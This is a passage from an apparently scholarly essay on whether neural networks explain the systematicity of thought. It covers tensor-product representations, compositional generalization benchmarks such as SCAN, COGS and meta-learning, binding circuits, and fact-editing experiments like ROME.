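Multiplying each row of the table for "Ann admires Bob" by this vector gives 2 − 1 = 1 and 1 − 1 = 0, so the result is (1, 0), which is Ann. The unbinding vector for the person admired is (0, 1), and it gives (1, 1), which is Bob. Applying the same two vectors to the table for "Bob admires Ann" gives Bob as the admirer and Ann as the person admired.

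The method works only if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If both roles were (1, 0), the two sentences would have the same table and nobody could tell who admired whom.

This explains much of systematicity. A network that can build the table for "Ann admires Bob" from these vectors needs no new vectors or operations to build the table for "Bob admires Ann".

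### Whether a recoverable part can be a cause

Fodor and McLaughlin reject this solution in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991). They stipulate that one expression is a classical constituent of another only if "the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened" (quoted in Aydede, *Language of Thought*, 1997). To token an expression is to produce an actual instance of it. Nobody can write "Ann admires Bob" without writing "Ann", so the word is present and can affect whatever reads the sentence.

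The table for "Ann admires Bob" fails this test. Its activations are 2, 1, 1 and 1. None is 0, so Ann's pattern (1, 0) does not occur among them. Bob's pattern appears in the right-hand column, but only because the admirer's role vector ends in 0. With most other choices of role vectors, neither pattern would appear. The next layer receives the four activations, not the separate tables that could be added to produce them. Fodor and McLaughlin argue that Ann's pattern cannot cause anything, because it is not there. They also accuse Smolensky of confusing a representation that has structure with one that merely represents structure, as a single codeword might stand for a whole sentence.

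They are right that Ann's pattern is not in the table, but the table still has a property that depends on who the admirer is. The top row is 2, 1 for every sentence about these two people, so only the bottom row varies:

| Sentence | Bottom row | Left number minus right number |
|---|---|---|
| Ann admires herself | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Ann admires Bob | 1, 1 | 0 |
| Bob admires Ann | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Bob admires himself | 2, 1 | 1 |

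A later unit with weights of 1 and −1 on the bottom row would output 0 whenever Ann was the admirer and 1 whenever Bob was, regardless of who was admired. In both of Ann's sentences, an experimenter could change the admirer from Ann to Bob by adding 1 to the left-hand number. On an interventionist theory, the identity of the admirer then counts as a cause of the later unit's output. The difference between the two numbers would also be the kind of common factor that Davies's causal systematicity requires.

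Fodor and McLaughlin could reply that this depends on a later unit having the right weights. That is true, but classical constituents also need something to read them. A machine that only copied whole expressions from one tape to another would contain the word "Ann" without responding to it separately. So the rejoinder shows that the parts of a tensor product are not present in the way words are present in a sentence, but it does not show that they have no effects. Aydede observes that Fodor and McLaughlin hardly argue for this further claim, apart from asking how else a process could respond to structure. He concludes that nobody yet knows whether processes can respond fully to structure without explicit constituents.

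### Processing a sentence without unpacking it

In 1990 the philosopher Tim van Gelder gave a general account of representations with recoverable parts. *B-RAAM* (Adamson and Damper, 1999) summarises the distinction on which his account depends. A written sentence has concatenative compositionality because it contains its words. Functional compositionality requires only reliable procedures for building a whole from its parts and recovering those parts, and concatenation is one of several ways to achieve this.

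Prime numbers provide a simple example. If Ann is 1 and Bob is 3, we can represent a sentence as 2 raised to the admirer's number, times 3 raised to the number of the person admired. "Ann admires Bob" becomes 2¹ × 3³ = 54, and "Bob admires Ann" becomes 2³ × 3¹ = 24. We can recover who admires whom by factorising, although neither 54 nor 24 contains a symbol for Ann or Bob. Van Gelder argued that networks with representations of this general kind could explain systematicity without a language of thought.

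Lormand answers with a story about tiny clerks in the head who write English sentences on blackboards and replace them with short codes when they run out of space. They have to turn the codes back into sentences before they can infer anything. Lormand thinks van Gelder's networks are in the same position. To plan breakfast using the belief that there is a cup with coffee and white sugar, a system has to regenerate representations of the cup and its contents and keep them linked. These representations are constituents, so the system has a language of thought and merely stores some of its sentences in compressed form. This is plausible for the number 54, since it is hard to see how a system could use it without factorising it first.

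Chalmers had already built a network to test whether unpacking is necessary. It used Jordan Pollack's recursive auto-associative memory, or RAAM, a network that learns to compress several patterns into one and then restore them. Chalmers's version compressed three patterns of 13 units each into a single pattern of 13 units. It could feed the result into another round of compression, which let it encode phrases inside sentences. The RAAM learned to encode and restore 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and their 125 passive counterparts, such as "Michael is loved by John".

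Chalmers then trained a second network to turn the compressed pattern for an active sentence directly into the pattern for its passive version. He trained it on 75 pairs and tested it on the other 50 active sentences. All 50 outputs decoded to the correct passive sentence. Training from passive to active worked equally well. A network that had memorised 75 unrelated pairs would have done no better than chance on the new ones. Chalmers concludes that the network responded to the sentences' structure without first extracting their words.

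The result is evidence against Fodor and McLaughlin, but the test was narrow. Each of the three positions had only five possible words, so a random sample of 75 sentences would almost certainly include every word in every position where it could occur, and the test sentences would only combine familiar items in new ways. They were also new only to the second network, because the RAAM had been trained on all of them. Chalmers found that a RAAM trained on just a sample of the sentences had a limited ability to encode the rest. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* attributes this to the codes chosen for the words, and reports 100% success on the original sentences with different codes.

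It is also uncertain whether the compressed patterns lacked constituents. Adamson and Damper mention a 1994 analysis in which Imre Balogh argued that the patterns contained explicit tokens of the words. Balogh disabled the units one at a time and found that particular groups of units mostly identified the word in a particular position. The network still generalised to new sentences, but if Balogh is right, it may have done so by working on something close to classical constituents.

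With tensor products, whether a process unpacks a representation may depend partly on how one describes the process. A network can turn the table for "Ann admires Bob" into the one for "Bob admires Ann" by keeping the left-hand column and replacing the right-hand column with the left minus the right. The new right-hand column is then 2 − 1 = 1 and 1 − 1 = 0, as it should be. This is a single operation on the whole table, and it works for any two people. But the same subtraction recovers the admirer, so one could equally say that the network extracts Ann and puts her in Bob's place.

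Fodor and Pylyshyn's requirement that one operation apply to representations of very different complexity would be a harder test. Chalmers's second network handled only one sentence pattern. In 1994, *On being systematically connectionist* reported that no major defender of the classical view had conceded in print that any connectionist model met the challenge.

### Whether systematicity has to be guaranteed

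Fodor and McLaughlin also object that connectionists have to explain why thought is always systematic, not just show that a network can be. This objection would apply even if a network could process structure without explicit constituents. Smolensky could wire a network to represent "Ann admires Bob" if and only if it represents "Bob admires Ann", but he could just as easily wire one to represent "Ann admires Bob" if and only if it represents the last of the Mohicans. Hadley noted that if this reasoning is correct, other existing connectionist systems would probably fail in the same way.

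Chalmers replies that the existence of unsystematic networks is irrelevant. A human brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, but this does not prevent systematicity from being a law of human psychology. A complete theory would need to identify a property that makes a network systematic, then show that normal development always leads to that property. Chalmers thinks connectionists have done the first but not the second, because psychologists understand so little about development.

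Classical theories do not guarantee systematicity either. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain the link between sentences by a grammatical rule that allows any noun phrase to come before or after a verb such as "admires". Their explanation depends partly on this particular rule. A grammar could instead have one class of names for admirers and another for people admired. Its sentences would still have constituents, and a machine could process them by their structure, but someone who learned it might be able to say that Ann admires Bob and not that Bob admires Ann. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite evidence that children never treat noun phrases in the two positions as having different structures, which a classical architecture permits but does not require. The classical explanation may still be simpler, since one general rule covers all the cases, but it too needs an assumption about which rules people acquire.

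Lormand considers two other ways to avoid the challenge. One is to say that systematicity is part of what it means to have thoughts, so that nobody would count as thinking that Ann admires Bob unless they could also think that Bob admires Ann. Psychology would then seem to have nothing to explain. Lormand answers by defining a "pseudothought" as a state just like a thought except that it lacks these links to other thoughts. Psychology would still have to explain why people have so many thoughts and never have mere pseudothoughts.

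The other way is to appeal to evolution. An insect might be able to represent only warm food, cold food, warm water and cold water, and natural selection could have given it a separate unit for each. Lormand accepts this for the insect, but not for people, who have vast numbers of thoughts that vary from person to person. In people, evolution is more likely to have produced a general mechanism for making systematic thoughts, and the two sides disagree about what that mechanism is.

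Some connectionists reject the first step of the argument. *Connectionism and the language of thought* describes critics who declined the challenge because they thought the supposed regularities were spurious. Fodor and Pylyshyn admit that it is uncertain exactly how systematic natural languages are. McLaughlin also mentions critics who say they do not understand the claim that thought is systematic, and responds by spelling it out and arguing that it is true. Exceptions such as idioms barely weaken the argument, because it needs only large families of related thoughts. Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast systematic minds with a mind capable of exactly seventy-four unrelated thoughts, which nobody seems to have.

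### What a network could add to a language of thought

Connectionists could accept that their networks implement a language of thought but deny that this makes the networks uninteresting. Aydede also argues that any network that fully met Fodor and Pylyshyn's two conditions would have a language of thought, even if it used tensor products. The conditions require constituents, and processes that respond to them. The language of thought hypothesis doesn't require the constituents to lie side by side, as words do on a page, because that is a matter of implementation. On this view, Fodor and McLaughlin are wrong to insist on explicit constituents, but van Gelder is also mistaken in thinking that a network without them avoids a language of thought.

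Part of the dispute is then about what to call such a network, but its implementation can still affect its behaviour. Suppose that the weights that extract the admirer from a tensor product are slightly wrong, so that the unbinding vector is (1, −0.9) instead of (1, −1). For "Ann admires Bob", the result is (1.1, 0.1), which is Ann's vector plus a tenth of Bob's, even though Bob is the person admired. A theory that included the vectors would predict this partial confusion between roles, but a theory that described only the symbols would not.

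Chalmers adds that compositionality is only one aspect of the mind. He imagines two behaviourists telling the first cognitive scientists that conditioning is a fact, so cognitive theories must either ignore it or merely implement behaviourism. Cognitive scientists did have to explain conditioning, but doing so did not make their theories behaviourist. Similarly, a network might handle compositional thought in a classical way and still provide a new account of perception, memory or motor control, where compositionality seems to matter less. This is a good defence of connectionism as a research programme, but it does not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn about reasoning, where their argument is strongest.

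A more recent defence of the language of thought relies much less on systematicity. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, in *The Best Game in Town*, argue that maps and other formats can also have compositional structure, so structure alone does not establish a language of thought. They look for six properties:

- **Discrete constituents:** one can delete "square" from "That is a pink square object" and leave the other parts intact, whereas in a picture the same region shows both the colour and the shape.
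- **Role-filler independence:** Ann remains the same constituent whether she is the admirer or the person admired, and the roles remain the same whoever fills them.
- **Predicate-argument structure:** a predicate combines with a subject to form something true or false, as in "Mary is tall".
- **Logical operators:** there are separate symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if".
- **Inferential promiscuity:** the representations are available for automatic inference, independently of natural language.
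- **Abstract content:** a symbol can stand for bottles in general without specifying a shape or colour.

A system can have some of these properties without the others, so a mind or a network could resemble a language of thought to a greater or lesser degree. This makes the question less all-or-nothing than Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues predict that the properties will tend to occur together, and report that they do in studies of visual perception, infants, animals and people's automatic social judgements.

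They doubt that tensor products have role-filler independence, because binding does not preserve the original elements. In the example, Ann adds 1, 0, 0 and 0 to the four activations as the admirer, but 1, 1, 0 and 0 as the person admired. But unbinding recovers the same vector, (1, 0), from either role. Ann therefore keeps her identity only if what matters is the vector that later processing can recover, rather than the pattern she adds to the activations.

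## Whether trained networks recombine known parts

Tensor products show that a network could represent "Ann admires Bob" and "Bob admires Ann" with the same vectors in different roles, but not that training produces such representations. To find out whether it does, researchers have tested trained networks on combinations absent from their training data and looked inside the networks that handle them well.

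### Withholding combinations from training

A large language model's correct answer to a new sentence is weak evidence that it recombines known parts, because its huge training text may have contained something very similar. Millière and Buckner explain that researchers therefore use artificial datasets, in which they decide exactly which combinations appear in training.

This line of research started with SCAN, a dataset in which a network translates simple commands into sequences of actions. For example, "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. In one version of the test, the training set contains "walk twice" and many other commands, but the verb "jump" occurs only by itself, paired with JUMP. The test then includes commands such as "jump twice". A network with a rule for "twice" that applies to any verb will answer JUMP JUMP, but one that has learned a separate response to each command has no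 basis for an answer.

*Generalization without systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2018) found that recurrent networks, which process a sequence one word at a time, could handle new commands that differed only slightly from the training commands, because a mix-and-match strategy was enough. The networks failed badly when a command required systematic recombination. Transformers given ordinary training did little better. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023), one trained on SCAN made no errors on new commands of familiar kinds but got 99.27% of the "jump" commands wrong.

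In a later dataset, COGS, networks must translate English sentences into logical formulas. According to *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026), transformers in the original experiments scored 96–99% on familiar kinds of sentence and 16–35% on the others. These averages combine very different results for recombining words and recombining structures. Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers are nearly perfect at putting a known word into a familiar structure, such as when a noun seen only as a subject becomes an object, but fail almost completely when the structure itself is new. In one test of new structures, a phrase like "on the mat" modifies a subject, although such phrases modified only objects in the training sentences.

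Some of these failures came from the way the benchmark writes its formulas, which number each word by its position in the sentence, counting from 0. In the formula for "A hedgehog ate the cake", the hedgehog is x₁, the eating is x₂ and the cake is x₄. In "A hedgehog on a mat ate the cake", the eating becomes x₅ and the cake x₇. If the training sentences have only short subjects, the main verb always gets a small number, so a network may get the numbering wrong for a long subject even if it correctly identifies who ate what. Millière and Buckner cite Z. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), who removed accidental links of this kind between structure and position without changing what the formulas meant. Standard transformers then did significantly better on the new structures.

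Specialised methods do better still. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) reports that many are nearly perfect on SCAN and COGS. However, they either require extra training data or change the network's architecture in ways that nobody has shown to work beyond these benchmarks. These results don't answer Fodor and McLaughlin's objection, because Fodor and McLaughlin always accepted that someone could wire a network to be systematic. To answer it, an ordinary network would have to become systematic through training.

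### Practice on many small languages

Lake and Baroni claimed in 2023 to have such an answer. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), trains a standard transformer to learn small artificial languages from a few examples. Each training episode has its own language, with four words that stand for colours and three that do something with the colours around them. A word's meaning can change between episodes, so memorising it doesn't help. The network receives study examples and a new query, and has to work out the answer from the examples.

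The language they used to compare the network with people has these rules, although the assignment of words to meanings varied:

| Expression | Meaning | Output |
|---|---|---|
| dax, wif, lug | Single colours | RED, GREEN, BLUE |
| dax fep | Repeat the colour three times | RED RED RED |
| wif blicket dax | Put one colour on both sides of the other | GREEN RED GREEN |
| dax kiki lug | Give the second part before the first | BLUE RED |

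The rules can be combined. In "wif blicket dax kiki lug", "wif blicket dax" gives GREEN RED GREEN, and "kiki" then puts BLUE in front, so the answer is BLUE GREEN RED GREEN.

Lake and Baroni gave 25 people 14 study examples and asked them to answer 10 new queries. They gave the answer that the rules require in 80.7% of cases. The transformer had about 1.4 million parameters and was trained on 100,000 episodes, none of which used this language. Its weights stayed fixed during the test. The network from the best of ten training runs was always right when it gave its most probable answer, and right in 82.4% of cases when the researchers instead sampled answers according to their probabilities. On queries that required a longer output than any study example, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%.

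The network also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as treating every word as the name of a single colour. The researchers had trained it to make such mistakes at roughly the rate people did, which weakens the evidence for a human-like mechanism. A symbolic model with the correct rules and the same biases built in predicted people's answers about as well as the network did. The network was clearly better than that model only in a separate experiment, in which people guessed the meanings of unknown words without any examples.

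A version of the method also worked on the older benchmarks. The figures are percentages of wrong answers:

| Test | Ordinary training | MLC |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, new commands of familiar kinds | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| SCAN, "jump" in combinations | 99.27 | 0.22 |
| SCAN, new uses of "around right" | 51.13 | 0.04 |
| SCAN, new uses of "opposite right" | 100.00 | 0.06 |
| COGS, familiar words in new combinations | 6.08 | 0.87 |

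These tests all concern words. MLC got everything wrong on SCAN commands that required longer outputs and on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS. Lake and Baroni say these tasks are about productivity, not systematicity. They also say that the method works when practice has included episodes of the same kind as the new one, and that meta-learning alone will not take a standard network beyond that range.

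### Failures on familiar material

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested the version of Lake and Baroni's network trained only on correct answers. They kept the study examples from the experiment with people and changed the query. Of 100 random queries, the network got 51 right under every assignment of words to colours, 24 under only some assignments and 25 under none.

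Translated into English, one of the troublesome queries is "red surround blue after blue thrice". The study examples show the word for blue only by itself. "Blue thrice" gives three blues, "red surround blue" gives red, blue, red, and "after" puts the three blues first. The network gave this answer under only 46% of the assignments, although it could handle "blue surround blue after blue thrice" in the same languages. Lake suggested to the critics that the order of the study examples might be the cause. Shuffling them raised the figure to 64%. Accepting another possible reading of the query would raise the two figures to 70% and 86%.

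Even with shuffled examples, accuracy was 76% when the study examples showed red only by itself, but 41% when they showed yellow only by itself. A rule that applies to any colour should work equally well for both. The network therefore does not treat its words as interchangeable labels, whereas a LISP program does treat its atoms that way.

Goodale and Mascarenhas also changed how many times "thrice" repeats a colour. The practice languages had included rules with outputs of two to eight colours. The network could not learn to repeat a colour nine times, or even once. A new network trained without rules of length four could not reliably repeat a colour four times, although it had practised lengths three and five. Lake and Baroni can reply that these rules lie outside the range of practice, the limit they had stated. That reply does not cover the query about red and blue, whose words and rules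 were all within the range.

Another criticism is that the original test required less recombination than it seemed to. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, compared the 200 languages that Lake and Baroni had set aside for validation with the 100,000 practice languages. When they ignored which word went with which colour or rule, 179 of the 200 used a set of rules that had already occurred together in a practice language. The network could have done well by recognising a familiar set of rules and working out which word stood for which colour or rule.

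They also ran the network ten times on each validation query. In its worst language it was right only 41% of the time. One word in that language doubled whatever came before it, but the study examples showed it only once, after a word that tripled, so that one colour became six copies. Other examples made clear that the preceding word tripled, so a person could infer that this one doubled, but the network often tripled instead.

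Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) report the most damaging result in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*. They trained their own copy of the transformer, which reached 95.2% on the validation queries, and gave it languages with two rules it had been trained on. The rule f reverses the order of the expressions on either side of it, and the rule g keeps their order. The study examples showed f and g in combination, and the network reproduced all of them correctly. The researchers then tested it on a query that applied three rules in a row, and separately on the inner part of that query and on the outer step.

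| Sequence of rules | Both parts correct when posed separately (%) | Whole query correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| f, g, f | 98.8 | 0 |
| g, f, g | 100 | 2.6 |

The network perfectly answered queries that applied f three times in a row, so length was not the problem. About 80% of its answers to the first kind of query matched the result of applying f three times, so it seems to have replaced an unfamiliar sequence with a familiar one.

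This failure falls within the limit Lake and Baroni stated, because the rules, lengths and kind of language were all typical of the practice episodes. It is also close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn meant by a lack of systematicity. A network that can perform each of two steps but not both together is like a person who understands "Ann", "Bob" and "admires" but is confused by one of the sentences they form.

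In a control experiment, Willkomm and colleagues paired a form of rule from the network's training with outputs that had appeared in training only with other forms. Accuracy was 95%, almost the same as for familiar pairings, so the network does recombine some parts. Its success depends on whether a query can be handled by putting new items into a pattern from training, and a chain of alternating rules apparently cannot be handled that way.

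### Whether people set the standard

Nobody has tested people on these new queries, and people made mistakes almost a fifth of the time on the original ones. A defender of MLC could therefore say that the network only needs to be as systematic as people. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better on the new queries, and the case of four repetitions makes this plausible. But Willkomm and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not refute the claim that the network makes mistakes where people do.

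Goodale and Mascarenhas also object to the standard. They imagine a language with only four sentences, which say that a is related to a, a to b, b to a and b to b. A list of the four would produce perfect behaviour. But if every speaker had exactly these four sentences, the list would not explain why none of them ever had just three, whereas an analysis into two names and a relation would. Goodale and Mascarenhas think that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for this kind of explanation, and that a network that merely imitates people's answers does not provide one.

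They are right about the original argument, but behaviour still matters to it because systematicity only needs explaining in systems that have it. Evidence about how often people break the pattern would affect how strict the explanation has to be. If people failed on alternating chains of rules as often as the transformer does, a theory that guaranteed success would be wrong about people.

### Recombination in larger language models

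MLC networks are tiny compared with commercial language models, which raises the question of whether greater size solves the problem. *Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adapted MLC to shapes on a grid. In one puzzle, the examples might show that L-shaped objects move down, green objects flip over, and objects next to a certain marker grow. Other examples combine two of these changes. The test shows a green L-shaped object next to the marker, and the model must apply all three changes to it. A network with 5.7 million parameters, trained by MLC, did much better than o3-mini, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

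The comparison favours the small network because it was trained on tens of thousands of puzzles of this type and the commercial models were not. The small network also relied on training examples that combined changes. Willkomm and colleagues point out that its accuracy on puzzles with three changes fell from 87% to 21% when Mondorf and colleagues removed the two-change examples from its training.

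Special training also helps larger models only to a degree. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) trained two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on SCAN, COGS and two other datasets. They compared ordinary training, which teaches a model to imitate the correct output token by token, with reinforcement learning, which rewards the output as a whole. On COGS, the models scored 81–82% with ordinary training and 83–84% with reinforcement learning using the better reward. On SCAN commands longer than those in training, the Llama model improved from 12% to 23% and the Qwen model from 18% to 23%. After ordinary training, the models' wrong answers often reproduced a structure that was common in the training set, much as the small transformer tended to answer as if it had been asked to apply f three times.

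Models that write out their reasoning before answering seem to do better. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (2026) has models state the rules behind a dataset, then scores those rules on compactness and number of errors. Reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 and o3-mini were generally more compositional than models that answered directly, but still fell short in most settings. Writing out intermediate steps could plausibly help with a query like the alternating chain, because once a model has written down the answer to the inner part, it only has to perform the outer step.

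All these models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of the limits of models in use at the end of 2026. The tests are also harder to interpret for newer models, because SCAN and COGS have been public for years and a controlled test only works if the experimenter knows what the model has not seen in training.

### Mechanisms for binding and retrieval

If researchers can find the parts inside a network, they don't have to infer them from its answers. The basic requirement for recombining parts is binding, which means keeping track of which parts go together. For example, after reading "Ann lives in Paris and Bob lives in Rome", a model needs to keep track of which person lives in which city.

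Millière and Buckner describe a mechanism that Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found in language models. The model adds an abstract "binding ID" vector to the representation of a person and a matching one to the representation of that person's city. The IDs occupy their own part of the activation space. In a small example of how this could work, with invented numbers, the first number in each pair identifies the person or city, and the second is the ID.

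| | Content alone | With binding ID |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | (2, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Paris | (6, 0) | (6, 1) |
| Bob | (3, 0) | (3, 2) |
| Rome | (7, 0) | (7, 2) |

Later layers identify Ann's city by matching its second number to hers. If an experimenter swapped the two cities' IDs, making Paris (6, 2) and Rome (7, 1), the model should answer that Ann lives in Rome. Feng and Steinhardt supported their account by intervening on activations, so their evidence does not come from probes alone.

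In this scheme, unlike in a tensor product, Ann contributes the same first number whatever she is bound to. That comes closer to the role-filler independence that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues require of a language of thought. The ID, which no designer put there, has no meaning apart from marking which things belong together, so it is a formal property in the strict sense.

Programs require a more demanding kind of binding. Suppose a program sets a to 7 and then sets b to a. To find the value of b, a system has to go from b to a and from a to 7, and it has to be able to do this whatever the letters and numbers are. Y. Wu and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on an artificial dataset of similar problems. According to Millière and Buckner, the networks learned to bind variables systematically by developing specialised circuits that use the vector space as an addressable memory. In a computer,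 an addressable memory stores each value at a location and retrieves it by the location's address, so the same retrieval operation works for any value.

Tang and colleagues (2025) worked out the algorithm a transformer uses to recombine parts in another artificial task. They identified some attention heads that pass on information about positions and others that retrieve the arguments of a function. This division suits a query like "dax fep", where the network has to find the word immediately before "fep" and then retrieve its colour. Neither step depends on which colour it is. If the same heads do this for every colour, they are a common cause of the kind that Davies's causal systematicity requires.

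These circuits are the best evidence so far that training alone can give a network something like variables and rules, but they come from narrow tasks. Willkomm and colleagues observe that circuit analyses have covered individual operations, such as applying one function, rather than a whole grammar. A network with a circuit that applies one function correctly can still get a chain of three wrong, the length at which their transformer failed.

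### Fitting tensor products to hidden states

Zhang and McCoy started with Smolensky's formula and checked how well it describes networks that nobody designed to follow it. They trained small recurrent networks to copy or reverse sequences of six symbols. For each network, they then trained a separate encoder to reproduce its internal state, leaving the network itself unchanged. The encoder had a vector for each symbol and each position. It combined each symbol's vector with the vector for its position by a tensor product, added up the products, and passed the sum through one more table of learned weights.

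R², the share of the variation in the activations that the encoder reproduces, averaged 0.94. Substitution accuracy, which is how often the network produces the correct sequence after its own state is replaced with the encoder's version, was 99.97%. The 6% of the variation that the encoder missed therefore made almost no difference to the output. This is good evidence that the network uses the structure, since a substitute that lacked something important would have caused errors.

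The results for natural language are less decisive. Zhang and McCoy used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. R² was above 0.90 for all three embedding models, which are designed to turn sentences into vectors. For three language models, they analysed the vector at the full stop and report only that R² was above 0.60. They suggest the fit is looser because a language model's training doesn't require that vector to summarise the sentence.

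Zhang and McCoy also tested whether the structure affects behaviour. They gave language models prompts such as "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", where the next word should be "actor". Ordinary activation patching replaces a state in this run with one from a run about a linguist. They instead used their formula to calculate the difference between the two states from the change of subject. In OLMo-2-13B, the effects of the calculated patches across layers and positions had a correlation of 0.9998 with those of the ordinary patches.

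Every sentence that the encoder had to fit has the same frame, with the subject as the second word and the object as the last, so the role that the researchers call "subject" could just as well be "second word". Passive sentences with the same meaning would separate these possibilities, because the one who sees comes last in "the chef will be seen by the actor". The frame also excludes sentences inside sentences, such as "the actor who saw the chef will help the nurse", where a role has to contain a structure with its own roles. Fodor and Pylyshyn's requirement that one operation work for expressions of any complexity applies especially to such cases.

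The good fit could also arise without a shared representation of each word across roles. If a network had one vector for the actor as subject and an unrelated vector for the actor as object, adding the right vectors would still describe its states. In the patching experiment, the encoder gave each of at most 82 words a list of 128 numbers, which is enough for its final table of weights to assign an unrelated vector to every combination of word and role. A close fit is therefore compatible with the arrangement that Fodor and Pylyshyn said would leave systematicity unexplained.

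The encoder's performance on combinations it has not been fitted to counts against this arrangement. If the actor as subject and the actor as object had nothing in common, an encoder fitted to the actor only as subject could not predict the network's state when the actor was the object. Zhang and McCoy report that, in an exploratory experiment, the encoder did generalise to held-out pairs of words and roles. This result bears more directly on systematicity than the high R² values do, and deserves a larger test.

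### Fodor's criteria as tests

In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) turned several criteria from Fodor's own later theory of concepts into tests, which they applied to modern networks on a simple visual task. The networks passed the tests of whether their concepts were grounded in visual input, modular and reusable. The tests did not settle whether the concepts had the causal role that Fodor's theory requires, and Lovering and Pavlick concluded that answering this would require better methods for analysing internal states.

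Fodor and McLaughlin also relied on the causal criterion in their argument against Smolensky. The binding IDs and the substitution experiments now provide some of the missing evidence, because in both cases changing the internal structure changes the output in the way expected from that structure. This evidence covers people, cities and sequences of symbols, but not the visual concepts that Lovering and Pavlick studied.

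### Which side of the dilemma the results favour

On Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma, networks either fail to explain systematicity or succeed by implementing a classical system. The results for MLC favour the first side, because its transformer was trained only on recombination and still failed on queries whose parts it could answer. The binding circuits favour the second. In the tasks where researchers have found them, they do much of what constituents do in a classical system. The network keeps a content separate from whatever it is bound to, and later steps use the binding regardless of the content.

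Defenders of classical architecture can cite both the failures and the successes as support. The failures show that training does not guarantee recombination, and the successes depend on variables, addresses and arguments, as symbolic programs do. Connectionists can also cite both results, since a standard architecture learned the variables by correcting errors, without anyone building them in. Smolensky expected symbolic descriptions to be approximately true of networks and to fail in some cases. A transformer that handles two rules but not three fits that expectation better than it fits what one would expect of a classical machine.

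Both sides can accept the same evidence because Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could implement a classical system. Finding one that does, even partly, cannot refute them. Woydt and colleagues say that a training method that reliably produced compositional abilities would contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn's main criticism. Chalmers had asked connectionists for much the same thing, a property that makes networks systematic and a reason why development always leads to it. Binding circuits are a good candidate for the property. The reason is still missing, since Willkomm and colleagues found the same breakdown in their own transformer and in one that Lake and Baroni had trained.

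## Whether internal states follow wording or meaning

Zhang and McCoy's results could not separate a word's role from its position in the sentence. Separating them requires sentences whose wording and meaning vary independently. "Ann admires Bob" and "Bob is admired by Ann" report the same fact in different words. "Bob admires Ann" uses the same words and pattern as the first sentence but reports a different fact. A state that tracks who admires whom should have the same effects for an active sentence and its passive, and different effects when Ann and Bob swap places.

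Both comparisons are necessary because a unit can pass either one without representing meaning. A unit that is always 0 doesn't change between active and passive, and a unit that detects the first word changes when the names change. A network receives only tokens, so all its states depend on wording in some way. The test shows which differences in wording don't affect later processing.

### Editing one fact and changing many sentences

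In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment much like the one Budding imagines for the Eiffel Tower, using two real language models.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested which internal states affect GPT-2 XL's recall of facts. The model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The experiment added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", then restored the model's internal states one at a time. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered an average of 8.7 points. The MLPs contributed much more to this effect than attention did.

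Their editing method, ROME, treats a table of weights W in one MLP as a memory that turns keys into values. The key k is the average activation at the end of the name "Space Needle" in various contexts. The value v is a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" instead. The new table is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

where C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and Λ is proportional to the difference between the new value and the old one. With this change, Ŵk equals v, while the values for other keys change as little as possible.

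Researchers inserted thousands of false facts, one at a time. They then checked rephrased prompts, where the false answer should be more likely than the true one, and prompts about similar subjects, where the true answer should remain more likely.

| Model and method | New answer preferred in rephrased prompts (%) | Correct answer preferred for similar subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 24.7 | 78.1 |
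| GPT-2 XL, ordinary further training | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, further training with limited changes | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Some edits also affected text that did not mention the edited property. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy.

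The new answers had a smaller lead in paraphrases, though. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer was on average 97.9 percentage points more likely than the old one in the edited prompt, but 62.7 points more likely in rephrased prompts. The rephrased prompts also kept the subject's name, on which the key depends. The results are therefore good evidence of a shared cause for many sentences containing "Space Needle", but nobody tested descriptions such as "the tower built for Seattle's 1962 World's Fair". The edits also worked in only one direction, so in this respect the stored association follows word order. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", although the two full sentences mean the same thing.

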